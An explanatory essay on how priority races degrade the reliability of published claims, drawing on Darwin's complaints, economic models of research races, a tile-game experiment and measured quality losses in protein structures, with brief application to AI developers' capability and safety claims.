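# How priority races degrade the reliability of published capability and safety claims

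## What a priority race is and what makes a published claim reliable

A priority race is a contest between rivals who are working on the same thing at the same time and gain more by finishing first than second. In science, such races grow out of the priority rule, by which credit for a discovery goes mainly to whoever makes it public first. A scientist who loses such a race has been "scooped". Companies that develop artificial intelligence also race to launch a stronger model or to announce that a model has solved a well-known problem. Customers, regulators and other researchers rely on what the companies publish with these launches and announcements. Naturalists were already complaining in the 1840s that rewarding speed made published work worse. People have since used surveys, models and measurements to study whether it does, by how much and through which steps.

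### Why scientists work for credit

The sociologist Robert Merton described the priority rule in a 1957 paper, drawing on centuries of disputes over who had discovered what first. Once a scientist publishes a result, anyone may use it. *For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008) explains Merton's view that the scientist then owns only colleagues' recognition for having found it. That recognition later brings well-paid posts, funded laboratories and prizes.

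The philosopher Felipe Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, breaks the modern priority rule into four parts. The first scientist or team gets the reward, and runners-up get little or nothing. The reward is prestige among peers more than money. It takes the form of prizes, promotions and discoveries named after the scientist, as with Parkinson's disease. Since the twentieth century, scientists have established priority by publishing in a peer-reviewed journal, the more prestigious the better. Romero adds that perceived priority is what counts, so a later discoverer who spreads the news better can get the credit.

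Zoologists permanently attached the surname of a species' first describer to its scientific name. Charles Darwin, then in the middle of a long study of barnacles, called this "a direct premium to hasty work, to naming instead of describing" in a letter to J. D. Hooker on 6 October 1848. On 29 January 1849 he wrote to Hugh Edwin Strickland, a zoologist who had helped draw up the rules of naming, and complained of "species-mongers" who won a permanent memorial with two or three lines of bad description. He wrote that every genus of barnacle had half a dozen names, and that no species in any of them had been carefully described. He proposed keeping the oldest name in force and dropping only the surname.

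Strickland's reply of 31 January 1849 defended the rule but granted that, with the surname attached, it encouraged "vanity and slovenly work". (The phrase "a premium on hasty and careless work", which the economists Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, follow Merton in crediting to Darwin, is Strickland's paraphrase of him.)

Darwin wrote to Strickland again on 4 February 1849 that he had found no rage for naming in mineralogy, where people knew that their only claim to merit was doing the work ably. Botany is a less clear contrast with zoology, because botanists also attached their surnames to species names. Yet Darwin had told Hooker that botany seemed to have suffered less, because the distinguishing features of plants are more obscure. If he was right, a reward for being first does most harm where poor work is easily accepted. This is one naturalist's judgement of fields he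 knew, and he blamed vanity, which differs from fear of a rival.

Fear of a rival is common, though. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American academic scientists in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. In *Competition in Science*, Hagstrom (1974) reported that more than 60 percent had at least once seen another scientist publish their discovery first, and about a third were concerned that it would happen to their current work. The scientists who published most and were cited most were the most likely to have lost a race.

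Hong and Walsh compared those answers with a 1998 survey, using only the mathematicians, physicists and experimental biologists in each. The share who were at least slightly concerned that a rival would get their result first rose from 64 to 74 percent. The share who did not feel safe discussing current work with everyone in their line of research rose from 49 to 72 percent, and reached 87 percent among experimental biologists. The later sample was much smaller (399 people, including sociologists whom the comparison leaves out). In the 1998 data, worry about rivals explained more of the variation in secrecy than patenting or industry funding did. Surveys of this kind measure worry and secrecy, but not the quality of what respondents went on to publish.

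### The case for the priority rule

Economists call knowledge a public good because once it is out, everyone can use it and its producer can hardly charge for it. A market left alone therefore produces too little of it. Partha Dasgupta and Paul David are among the economists who worked on this problem, in a 1994 paper that Hong and Walsh cite. Giving credit for being first does much to solve it. Scientists get no credit for a discovery they keep to themselves, so the reward encourages them both to do the work and to disclose it early. A large prize for first place also makes people work harder, a standard result in economists' models of tournaments. But Hill and Stein credit Dasgupta and David with warning that competition for priority can also push researchers into "deviant" behaviour, such as secrecy and incomplete disclosure.

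Strickland argued in 1849 that zoologists should credit the first description rather than the best one. Anyone can look up the date of a first description, and two zoologists who do so separately will nearly always agree. Which description is best is a matter of opinion, and someone with better instruments may write a better one twenty years later. If the best description got the credit, zoologists would keep competing forever for the honour of coining new names.

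One ingenious defence of priority races concerns how scientists divide their labour. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. Method I is more promising than method II, so chemists who care only about the truth, and who judge each method on its merits, all choose method I. If the structure can be found only with method II, they never find it.

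Now suppose the chemists want a prize. In Kitcher's model, a method with n people working on it succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the highest probability the method can reach and k measures how quickly extra workers help. Each person's chance of winning is that probability divided by n, so chemists switch methods whenever the other one offers them a better chance. With N chemists and a large enough k, they stop switching when roughly p₁N/(p₁ + p₂) of them are on method I.

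Suppose there are 100 chemists, the two methods' chances of success have ceilings of 50 and 40 percent, and k is 0.1. If everybody uses method I, the community has a 50 percent chance of an answer. Prize-seekers settle at 56 on method I and 44 on the other, which raises the chance to 89 percent, almost exactly what a perfect planner would achieve. This result depends on the shape of the curve. Kitcher found that when a method needs a critical mass of people before it yields anything, a large community can get stuck on method I unless whole laboratories move together.

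In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) went further and argued that rewarding only the winner allocates researchers especially well when a second success adds little to what the first has already given society. He took this situation to be typical of science. Michael Weisberg questions the models. On a project page also titled *Division of Cognitive Labor*, he reports that he and Ryan Muldoon got qualitatively different behaviour when they slightly weakened two key assumptions.

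The assumption that matters more for the reliability of published claims is Kitcher's stipulation that everyone can recognise an answer as correct or incorrect once somebody delivers it. Strevens's argument needs a similar assumption, because a second success is worthless only if the first one was right. Romero challenges this assumption, writing that winners take all but may not contribute all. When a first result may be wrong and nobody can tell by looking, a team that arrives second with the same experiment has provided a check, but the priority rule gives it almost no credit.

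### What it means for a claim to be reliable

Reliability here means how likely a published claim is to hold up at its stated strength when someone independent checks it. A claim can fail that check in four ways.

A published claim can be false, because the effect does not exist, or overstated, as when a treatment that helps some patients is reported as a cure. It can be incomplete, like the barnacle descriptions that gave only a few prominent external features and left Darwin guessing which species they described. It can also be impossible to check. In the seventeenth century, Galileo and Robert Hooke announced discoveries as anagrams, which established the date of a claim without revealing its content to rivals. Modern secrecy can have a similar effect. Hong and Walsh cite a survey of academic life scientists by Campbell and colleagues (2002), in which 28 percent said that secretive behaviour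 had prevented the verification of published research.

Because reliability is judged "at the strength stated", an author can achieve it by checking more or by claiming less. A team in a hurry could publish the same data as preliminary evidence without harming reliability. Reliability is also distinct from importance, and it is not quite the same as what Hill and Stein call quality of execution. For example, a protein structure can be correct but less detailed than it could have been. Evidence that racing lowers quality therefore bears on reliability only to the extent that poor execution makes claims fail or makes them stronger than the data support.

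AI developers publish two main kinds of claims. A capability claim states what a model can do, for example that it solved an open problem or reached a certain score on a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. A safety claim states that a model lacks a dangerous ability or tendency, or that its safeguards are adequate. Developers report a model's tests, risks and safeguards in a document called a system card, or in a shorter version called a model card.

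Haste can weaken capability claims and safety claims in different ways. A capability claim usually rests on something the model did, and the developer may have picked the most flattering run or left out the test conditions. A safety claim often rests on testers not finding something they looked for, so its strength is limited by how long they searched.

### Telling a race apart from its neighbours

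Many unreliable claims have nothing to do with racing. Rivalry is not the cause if the claimant would have published the same thing at the same time even knowing for certain that nobody else was working on it.

Pressure to publish many papers is easy to confuse with a priority race. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath, 2016) models laboratories that compete for prestige and jobs on the number of papers they produce. Successful laboratories give rise to more new laboratories, which inherit their methods. Effort improves a laboratory's data, but success depends on the number of papers, so careless methods can spread even if nobody cheats and no two laboratories pursue the same result. Someone who needs many papers also has reason to hurry all of them, while someone in a race has reason to hurry the ones that rivals are working on.

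Fraud differs from hurried checking because a scientist who fabricates data knows the claim is unsupported, while one who stops checking a week early usually believes it. Merton counted fabrication as a rare response to the pressure for priority, so a race can motivate fraud, but it takes separate evidence to show that it did. Marketing would continue without a race, since a company with no competitors still wants its product to look good. Rivalry might lead a company to publish earlier, check less, or choose a comparison because of what another company announced the week before.

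A fierce fight over priority doesn't mean the work itself is unreliable either. Isaac Newton worked out his version of calculus in the 1660s and kept most of it back for decades, so he did not rush it, however hard he later fought for credit. Gottfried Leibniz found his own version in the 1670s and published first, in 1684. The dispute over credit was bitter, and the Royal Society sided with Newton. But both men's methods worked, and any competent mathematician could test them on a problem with a known answer. The false claim in the dispute was the charge of plagiarism, since historians now think the two men worked independently.

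### The argument in four premises

The case that priority races make published claims less reliable comes down to this:

1. Being first pays more than being second.
2. More time or more checking would make the claim more reliable.
3. Claimants who fear a rival stop sooner, or select the results that flatter them.
4. Readers cannot see this at publication, and correction comes after people have used the claim.

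If all four hold, the claims published in a race are less reliable than those the same people would have published without a rival. The race may still be good on balance, because a rougher answer two years earlier can be worth having, particularly if somebody improves it soon afterwards.

Premise 1 does not require that the winner take everything. Stein (2021) found that scooped teams in structural biology received 20 percent fewer citations, so they lost some credit but kept most of it. Premise 3 depends more on what claimants believe about the risk of being scooped than on the risk itself. Kellogg Insight (2025), the research magazine of Northwestern University's business school, reports that scientists estimated their chance of being scooped at 27 percent when it was 3 percent, so a race can shorten work even where scientists greatly overestimate the risk.

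Premise 2 is plausible in general but can be false for a particular claim. Another month before publication does not make a correct and complete proof more reliable, nor does it improve a measurement that is already as good as the instrument allows. The premise applies most strongly to claims that depend on many small checks, any of which a tired team might skip.

Romero argues that peer review does not undermine premise 4, because referees judge whether an experiment's method was sound and do not repeat the experiment. His example is a 2011 paper by the psychologist Daryl Bem, who reported that people remembered words better in a memory test if they practised those words after the test. The paper contained nine experiments on more than 1,000 participants, met the standards of its field, and got past two editors and four reviewers at a leading journal. Rivalry plays no part in Romero's account,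 but the case shows how little a reader can learn about a claim's reliability from a well-made paper. An author's haste does little harm to readers who can check the claim in an afternoon, as with a method in calculus, but readers who would need a new laboratory experiment, or access to a model that only its developer holds, have to take the claim on trust until they can check it.

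## Why fear of being beaten shortens the work

A team with a publishable result can usually improve it by working longer, but every extra week gives a rival another chance to publish first. Several economists have modelled this choice, including Hill and Stein, who designed their model to be tested on protein structures. Their model offers a reason why the most important projects may also be the most hurried.

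### A model of two teams

Two teams have the same idea. Each first decides how much time and money to spend on starting the project, which for a structural biologist means trying to grow a protein crystal. Spending more makes success more likely, with diminishing returns. A team that succeeds then decides how long to work before publishing. This is the maturation time, m.

Quality, Q(m), is the fraction of the project's potential that the team has achieved. It rises with m towards a maximum of 1, quickly at first and then more slowly. The potential, P, is the value of a perfect result, so a protein that matters for drug development has a high P. The winner of the race gets a share w of the value of its result, P × Q(m), as credit, and the loser gets a smaller share, l, of the value of its own result. Many earlier models set l to zero.

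Neither team can see what the other is doing. Each knows only the probability, g, that its rival managed to start. It also believes that the rival is equally likely to have started at any moment within a period Δ before or after its own start. If π is a team's chance of finishing first, it chooses the m that maximises

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πw + (1 − π)l]

The first factor makes later results worth less, at a rate of r per year. The bracket is the share of credit that the team can expect. Working longer raises Q(m) but lowers both the first factor and π. The team should stop when quality is growing, in percentage terms, no faster than delay is eating away the rest of the payoff. If h is the rate at which delay does so, a team with no rival has h = r. When two rivals follow the same plan, Hill and Stein show that

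h = r + g(w − l) / (Δ × [2w − g(w − l)])

The added term is larger when a rival is more likely, when the gap between the winner's and loser's shares is wider, and when the teams start closer together. A team stops earlier when h is higher.

Hill and Stein derive three propositions:

1. When a rival is more likely to have entered, teams spend less time on the project and quality falls.
2. Projects with more potential attract more investment, so they are more likely to turn into races.
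3. Projects with more potential are therefore finished sooner and done less well.

The third proposition depends on the second. A problem's importance, P, multiplies the whole payoff, so it does not directly affect when a team stops work. A team certain it had no rival would spend as long on a minor protein as on a famous one. Importance lowers quality only by attracting competitors, so the model gives no reason to expect rushed work on an important problem that only one laboratory is equipped to study.

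### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Let Q(m) = 1 − e^(−m), with m in years, so one year of work achieves 63 percent of the potential and two years achieve 86 percent. Let r be 0.1 and the winner's share 1, and let the rival start up to half a year earlier or later.

Quality now grows at the rate e^(−m), which is e^(−m)/(1 − e^(−m)) as a proportion of the quality already reached. Setting this equal to h gives e^(−m) = h/(1 + h). The best time to stop is therefore m = ln(1 + 1/h), and the quality at that point is 1/(1 + h).

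With no rival, h is 0.1. The team works for ln(11), or about 2.4 years, and reaches a quality of 0.91.

Now suppose a rival certainly exists and the loser gets half as much credit as the winner. Both teams follow the same plan, so each has an even chance of winning and expects a credit share of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The rival's possible starting dates span one year, so delay lowers a team's chance of winning at a rate of 100 percentage points per year, or about two per week. Losing halves the credit, so delay reduces expected credit at a rate of 0.5 per year, which is two-thirds of 0.75. Adding the 0.1 for discounting gives an h of about 0.77. The team stops after 0.83 years, or ten months, with a quality of 0.57.

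If the loser gets 0.9, the expected share is 0.95 and each year of delay loses only 0.1. Then h is about 0.21, so the team works for 1.8 years and reaches 0.83.

Scientists overestimate how much they would lose by being scooped, as well as how likely it is. In a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein estimate that being scooped reduces citations by 21 percent, while the 822 structural biologists they surveyed expected a 59 percent reduction. The table treats citations as credit and adds both figures to the example, along with a race in which the loser gets nothing.

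| Situation | h | Years of work | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0.10 | 2.4 | 0.91 |
| Certain rival, loser gets 90% | 0.21 | 1.8 | 0.83 |
| Certain rival, loser gets 79% (measured) | 0.33 | 1.4 | 0.75 |
| Certain rival, loser gets 50% | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Certain rival, loser gets 41% (feared) | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Certain rival, loser gets nothing | 2.10 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

On these numbers, about two-fifths of the damage comes from the actual race (0.91 to 0.75) and the rest from exaggerated fear (0.75 to 0.52). The model excludes exaggerated fear because it assumes that teams know the shares and judge the chance of a rival correctly.

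Both teams would gain if they could agree to work for 2.4 years each. They would still have even chances of winning, and in the example with a loser's share of one half, each could expect a payoff more than a third higher, even after accounting for the delay. But a team that trusted its rival to wait that long could publish six months earlier and be certain to win. Hill and Stein also show that someone who cared only about the result, not who got the credit, would choose the same maturation time as a team with no rival. Since r already includes the value of having an answer early, the extra haste does only harm in this model.

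*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015; journal version 2017) is an important forerunner of Hill and Stein's model. In it, two researchers have breakthroughs at random moments, keep them private, and decide how long to develop them. The winner takes everything. In the simplest case, a researcher develops an idea until the percentage growth rate of its value falls to the rate at which rivals have breakthroughs, which is much the same stopping rule as Hill and Stein's. Making researchers better at having ideas can therefore lower the quality of what they publish, because each expects to be overtaken sooner. Hill and Stein added a share for the loser and the decision about which projects to enter. Their prediction about important projects comes from that entry decision.

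### Habits that spread by success

Hill and Stein's teams calculate how long to work on a project, but real scientists may just do what worked for their supervisors. In *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) show that such copying can be enough to shorten the work. They used an agent-based model, a computer simulation of many individuals who each follow simple rules. Their simulated scientists investigate questions and earn rewards for their results, and the next generation tends to copy the successful ones.

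In the simulation, sample size evolves. A scientist who collects a larger sample is more likely to detect a real effect but takes longer and may be scooped. When the simulation rewarded priority, the population drifted towards smaller samples, and more intense competition made them smaller still. The drift does not require scientists to fear a rival, because those with small samples get more of the credit and so more imitators.

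Sample size bears more directly on reliability than Hill and Stein's Q, which can mean precision or completeness. Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, using the usual statistical threshold, which lets through 5 percent of the false ones. They will get 45 false findings whatever the sample size. If their samples are large enough to detect 80 percent of real effects, they will also get 80 true findings, so 64 percent of their positive results will be right. If their samples are small and detect only 20 percent, they will get 20 true findings, and the share will fall to 31 percent.

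Two changes to the rules weakened the effect in the simulation. The first, scoop protection, gives scientists who finish second more of the reward, so they lose less if collecting a larger sample makes them finish second. Some journals have adopted versions of it. The second was a longer set-up time for every study, whatever its size. If each participant takes a day to test, a scientist can run five studies of 20 people in the time a colleague needs for one study of 100. If every study also takes 50 days to prepare, each small one takes 70 days and the large one 150, so the hasty scientist's advantage shrinks from five to one to about two to one. Tiokhin and colleagues suggest that pre-registration, in which scientists record their plans before collecting data, may work in the same way by adding set-up time. They also warn that faster journal decisions could encourage lower-quality work.

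In a commentary, *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, Tiokhin recalls that a reviewer at the first journal his team tried found both of the simulation's main results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model". The criticism is fair, because if large samples take time and latecomers lose credit, small samples are bound to do well. The simulation shows that the argument is coherent, but not that scientists behave this way. The team had not expected one result, that larger rewards for negative findings also led to smaller samples. A small study often finds nothing even when there is something to find, so if journals reward negative findings well, scientists have little reason to run a big one.

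Evidence on careers raises a doubt about evolutionary models in general. If success goes to people who work fast and carelessly, researchers should be producing more papers. *More Papers, Not More Output* (Leibel, 2026) followed more than 200,000 early-career researchers in five areas of science, engineering and health between 1996 and 2024. Recent cohorts were named on more papers but worked in much larger teams. Once Leibel divided the credit among co-authors, output per researcher was flat or falling in every field. This is a bigger problem for Smaldino and McElreath's model, in which laboratories compete on the number of papers, than for a model of priority races, in which a scientist can win by publishing the same number sooner. Leibel did not measure how careful the papers were.

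### A test with 260 students

Tiokhin and Derex had already tested the behaviour behind the model on 260 students at Arizona State University, in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (2019). Each student saw grids of 25 black tiles, could uncover one tile per second, and had to guess whether most of the tiles in a grid were yellow or blue underneath. Students gained a point for a right guess and lost one for a wrong guess. Some played alone for 20 minutes. Others played the same grids against the record of an earlier student, and scored nothing on a grid if that student had already guessed it correctly.

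Students with a rival uncovered 3.7 fewer tiles per grid than students who played alone, and were 7 percentage points less likely to guess correctly. This is stronger evidence than it may look, because the students who played alone also had a reason to hurry. A quick guess left them time for more grids. Students with a rival played a fixed set of grids, so speed could earn them points only by helping them beat the rival.

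The experiment also tested whether competition makes people work harder, a possible benefit that neither model allows for. Half of the students had to solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile, so they could gather information faster by working harder. Among these students, those with a rival solved the problems no faster than those without, and still uncovered about three fewer tiles. Tiokhin and Derex count this result as inconclusive by the standard they had set in advance. The experiment was also a short game played for a few dollars, which makes it weak evidence of how hard people will work for a career.

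### When rivals can see each other

Hill and Stein assume that competing teams don't know how far along their rivals are. That assumption fits structural biology, where 80 percent of the scientists they surveyed said they rarely or never circulate findings before a journal publishes them. In other races, the contestants have a good idea of who is ahead.

Race pressure can ease when rivals can see each other's progress. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) modelled such firms in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. If the leader can guarantee that it stays ahead, the follower drops out, even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. If the same happened in Hill and Stein's model, the leader could take its time. But firms in the 1983 model compete hard when they are nearly level.

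Researchers may spend less time developing their work when they know a rival is level with them than when they are unsure. Bobtcheff and colleagues point out that if two researchers both knew they had made the same breakthrough at the same moment, and the winner took everything, neither would spend any time developing it. In their model, researchers have room to wait because they are uncertain about their rivals' progress.

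Models of AI development show the same two effects, though they deal with safety precautions rather than published claims. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, developers compete less when they learn that they are far apart and cut corners on safety when they learn that they are close. In an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, *Racing to the precipice*, knowing more about rivals increases the danger.

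Real followers do not always give up either. Doraszelski (2003) describes how Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998. The project sped up and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003, but Celera, which had started far behind, finished a draft in 2000 and by his account won. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people could choose an unsafe option that moved them forward faster but raised their risk of a setback if they won. As the title indicates, falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe option.

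Secrecy is also partly a choice. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing interim advances. The same rewards that intensify a race may therefore also make firms' progress harder to see.

### When more time adds little

How much a race lowers quality depends on how long the work keeps improving. Suppose quality in the worked example approached its maximum twelve times as fast, as it might for a result that needs only a few months of checks. A team with no rival would stop after about five months with a quality of 0.99. A team certain to face a rival, with a loser's share of one half, would stop after about three months with a quality of 0.94. The race therefore lowers quality by 5 points, compared with 34 in the original example.

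Shorter projects do not necessarily produce worse work. Bobtcheff and colleagues show that when the tools for developing an idea improve, researchers may spend less time on it and still produce something better. Showing that racing does harm therefore requires comparing projects that used similar tools but faced different levels of competition.

Some technologies do need a long time to become dependable, and the pressure can then affect when rivals start using them. Liu and Wong (2023), in *Strategic Exploration*, model rivals who search among many possible technologies. In their model, competition leads rivals to put unreliable technologies into use too early instead of waiting for them to mature.

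### When mistakes are costly

A scientist who publishes a mistake may lose more than the credit for that paper, but neither model includes a loss of reputation. We can add this loss to the worked example by treating Q as the probability that the claim is right and assuming that a wrong claim takes away as much as a right one would have earned. The payoff then depends on 2Q − 1 instead of Q, which halves the gap between the quality reached and perfect quality. In the race with a loser's share of one half, quality rises substantially, from 0.57 to 0.78, but it is still lower than without a rival, where it rises from 0.91 to 0.95.

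The students in Tiokhin and Derex's experiment behaved similarly. Those with a rival guessed too soon, even though a wrong guess lost them as much as a right one earned.

The calculation also assumes that somebody exposes every wrong claim. If half of the wrong claims go unnoticed and earn full credit, their gains cancel the penalties on the other half, and quality in the race returns to 0.57. It falls further if fewer are exposed. The *Report on reproducibility in condensed matter physics* (2025) suggests that exposure varies a lot within a field. Other physicists have disproved some high-profile claims within weeks. But scientists may have an interest in making their methods hard for competitors to copy, and the rewards of a prominent paper can sometimes outweigh the penalties for sloppy work.

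## Protein structures, where the loss of quality was measured

In most fields, researchers can't test a model like Hill and Stein's because there is no record of how long a scientist worked on a paper and no common scale for the quality of the work. Structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, has both. Its scientists share an archive, the Protein Data Bank, which opened in 1971 with seven structures and held nearly 150,000 by 2018. Since the late 1990s, most journals have required authors to deposit a structure there before publishing it. The archive holds dates for each project, groups structures of the same protein, and gives every structure quality scores.

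### How scientists solve and score a structure

A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, too small to see under an ordinary microscope. Scientists usually work out its shape by X-ray crystallography. They first grow crystals from a concentrated solution of the protein, which takes slow trial and error with temperature, acidity and additives. They then take the crystals to a synchrotron, a large facility that produces intense X-rays, and record the pattern of spots a crystal makes when it scatters the beam. They use the spots to calculate a map of where the electrons are, and fit a model of the atoms into it. Finally, they compare the pattern their model would produce with the real one and adjust the model until they are satisfied.

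To save time, a team can accept a mediocre crystal or stop adjusting the model early. The first shortcut is harder to undo because a better crystal requires a new experiment.

Hill and Stein combined three of the archive's scores into one index of quality:

- Resolution is the finest detail that the X-ray data can show, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), so lower is better. Below 1.5 Å scientists can make out individual atoms, and above 4 Å the positions of single atoms mean nothing.
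- R-free measures how badly the model fits a tenth of the data that the scientist set aside and did not use in building it. A perfect model would score 0 and a random arrangement of atoms about 0.63.
- Ramachandran outliers are places where the protein's backbone bends at an unrealistic angle, which usually means a mistake in the model.

Authors can improve these scores only by doing better work. The archive's software calculates or checks them from the experimental data, and in 2014 the archive ran the same checks on all its older structures.

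Hill and Stein measured speed by counting the days from when a team collected its X-ray data to when it deposited the finished structure. This measure leaves out the months spent growing crystals and includes the time spent writing the paper, so they interpret their results on speed more cautiously than those on quality.

### Important proteins and hurried work

To test the prediction that the most important projects are the most hurried, Hill and Stein estimated each structure's importance by predicting how often other papers would cite it in its first three years. They used only facts a scientist could have known before starting, such as the type of protein, the species it came from and how many papers already discussed it. The prediction is rough and explains about 18 percent of the variation in citations.

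Two teams counted as racing if the loser had already deposited its structure when the winner's became public. The archive keeps deposits secret until publication, for at most a year, so neither team could have copied the other. The main comparison covers 16,215 structures from university and company laboratories, each the first structure of its protein.

Hill and Stein compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th. The more important structures were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race, an increase of more than 60 percent on a base of about 6 percent. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically take 1.8 years, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. In terms of resolution alone, that is roughly 0.35 Å worse, against an average of 2.2 Å.

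A preference for famous proteins among careless scientists can't fully explain the quality gap. When Hill and Stein compared each senior scientist's important projects with the same person's minor ones, the gap shrank to about 0.5 standard deviations but remained clear. The difference in time shrank to about six weeks, which could be chance. Journals' standards don't explain the quality gap either. In 2007 the structural biologists Brown and Ramaswamy found that structures in top general journals tended to be worse than those in specialist ones, but Hill and Stein found the same decline in quality as importance rose among papers in a single journal.

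The most direct test gave a weaker result. Structures that turned out to be in a race took five months less than the others but were of practically the same quality. Hill and Stein attribute this to their measure of racing, which counts a race only when both rivals were close to publication. Scientists hurry because of the rivals they think they have, most of whom never appear in the archive.

To get round this, Hill and Stein compared human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race and, if anything, slightly simpler. Their structures were finished about two months sooner and scored about 0.2 standard deviations lower on quality. This is good evidence that races lower quality only if human proteins differ in no other way that affects it, which Hill and Stein admit is hard to show. Taken literally, the estimate also implies that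 going from no chance of a race to a certain one lowers quality by seven standard deviations, which isn't believable. Scientists most likely perceive a difference in competition much larger than 3.3 points, but human proteins could also differ in some other way that affects the result.

### Are important proteins simply harder?

A protein that matters for medicine might also crystallise badly. Its structure would then be of lower quality even if the team had unlimited time.

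Hill and Stein first adjusted for size, measured by molecular weight, number of amino acids and number of atoms, since large proteins are harder to crystallise and to model. Size predicted quality very well, tripling the share of the variation that they could explain, but adjusting for it reduced the gap between important and minor proteins by only about a tenth. Size therefore explains little of the gap. They had already left out membrane proteins, which are notoriously difficult, but other kinds of difficulty are harder to rule out, because a single amino acid can determine whether a protein forms good crystals, and nobody has found a reliable way to predict that.

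The second reply tests for hidden difficulty by looking at researchers who had less reason to race. If important proteins are harder to solve, they should be harder for these researchers too. From about 2000, governments funded structural genomics groups to solve as many different kinds of protein as possible, so that other scientists could solve related ones more easily. The groups deposited nearly 15,000 structures. Only 19 percent of their structures in Hill and Stein's sample ever appeared in a journal, compared with 83 percent of everyone else's.

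Structure quality fell with a protein's importance by 0.26 standard deviations in the structural genomics groups and by 0.65 in the other laboratories. The two produced structures of about equal quality for minor proteins. Hill and Stein treat the difference between the two declines, about 0.4 standard deviations, as their best estimate of the harm from competition. They call it a conservative lower bound because the structural genomics groups may also have cared somewhat about priority.

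Treating 0.4 as a lower bound assumes that hidden difficulty rises with importance equally in both groups. The structural genomics groups generally worked on smaller and less studied proteins, and if they also avoided the hardest of the important ones, 0.4 is too high. Still, difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large that appears only where competition is fierce.

The same comparison gives mixed evidence about time. Structural genomics groups spent nearly two months longer on important proteins than on minor ones, while other laboratories spent less time on important proteins, as the model predicts. But structural genomics groups took over a year less on average than other laboratories to go from collecting data to depositing a structure, and their structures were no worse. Hill and Stein explain that these groups rarely stopped to write a paper. Much of the measured time is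 therefore writing time, and some of the two and a half months that teams saved on important proteins may have come from writing faster.

### What scientists say they would do

For their third reply, Hill and Stein ran a survey experiment that randomly assigned which respondents faced a rival. They sent it to just over 3,000 structural biologists and received 309 complete answers. Each respondent imagined having preliminary results for a project. Some read that the project would probably appear in a top journal, others that it would suit a middling one. The first group put the chance that another team was working on something very similar at 72 percent, and the second group put it at 57 percent.

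In a second question, some respondents read that a rival was very unlikely (less than a 10 percent chance) and others that one was almost certain (more than 90 percent). The first group expected to take 17 months to finish and submit the work, and the second expected to take 11. Respondents also said which of six precautions they would take before submitting, such as repeating the key experiments, reviewing the computer code and proofreading the manuscript. An almost certain rival lowered the score on an index of all six by 3.4 percent. The reduction was between 5 and 10 percent for repeating the main experiment and running additional ones.

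Faced with a rival, respondents planned to spend about a third less time on the project but to skip hardly any of the checks. They may have been reluctant to admit that they would skip a check, or they may have meant to do each one less thoroughly. They may also have planned to put other projects aside and work harder on this one, so that they would finish sooner without doing less work. The survey cannot separate these explanations, but it does establish that the threat of a rival, with everything else equal, makes scientists plan to finish much sooner.

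Hill and Stein put the same questions to scientists in nine other fields, from ecology and optics to social psychology, and received 8,237 complete answers in all from nearly 100,000 invitations. When a rival was likely, scientists in every field planned shorter projects, and in nearly every field they planned fewer checks. Structural biologists saw a much stronger link between a project's importance and the chance of a rival than scientists in the other fields did, perhaps because everyone in structural biology can see which proteins remain unsolved. The tendency for the most important work to be the worst done is therefore probably weaker in other fields.

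Unlike survey respondents, the students in Tiokhin and Derex's tile game had money at stake, about 15 cents a grid, and the experimenters knew the right answers. The experimenters also fixed the order in which colours appeared, whichever tiles a student clicked, so students with and without a rival saw evidence in the same order. The students with a rival gathered less evidence and were wrong more often. Tiokhin and Derex submitted their hypotheses and planned analysis to the journal before collecting the data, so they are unlikely to have picked out a lucky result.

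Two features of the game affect how far the finding applies to scientists. The rival had already finished playing, so could not speed up in response to the student, as a real competitor might. Students also faced no penalty for a wrong guess once the rival had guessed correctly. Tiokhin and Derex assumed that scientists who have been scooped also escape the penalty for a mistake. Where that is untrue, scientists have more reason to be careful than the students did.

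### Doing the work twice

Some of the lost quality matters for drug design. A rough structure may be enough to understand what a protein does, but designing a drug to fit the protein generally takes a resolution of 2.5 Å or better and an R-free of 0.25 or lower. About 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories miss the resolution threshold, and about 45 percent miss the R-free threshold. Hill and Stein found that fewer drugs target proteins whose best structure falls short of these limits. This may be partly because scientists have more reason to improve the structure of a protein that drug companies already care about.

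Readers can look up a structure's resolution, however, so they can see much of the damage at publication, and a coarse structure need not mislead them. Ramachandran outliers are more worrying for reliability because they usually mark errors, and the important structures did worse on this measure too.

Other scientists later made up most of the loss. Hill and Stein looked for newer structures of each protein and kept the best one. These closed about 75 percent of the gap between the original structures and what Hill and Stein estimated structural genomics groups would have produced. The first improved structure came after 3.1 years on average, and the best one after 4.1 years.

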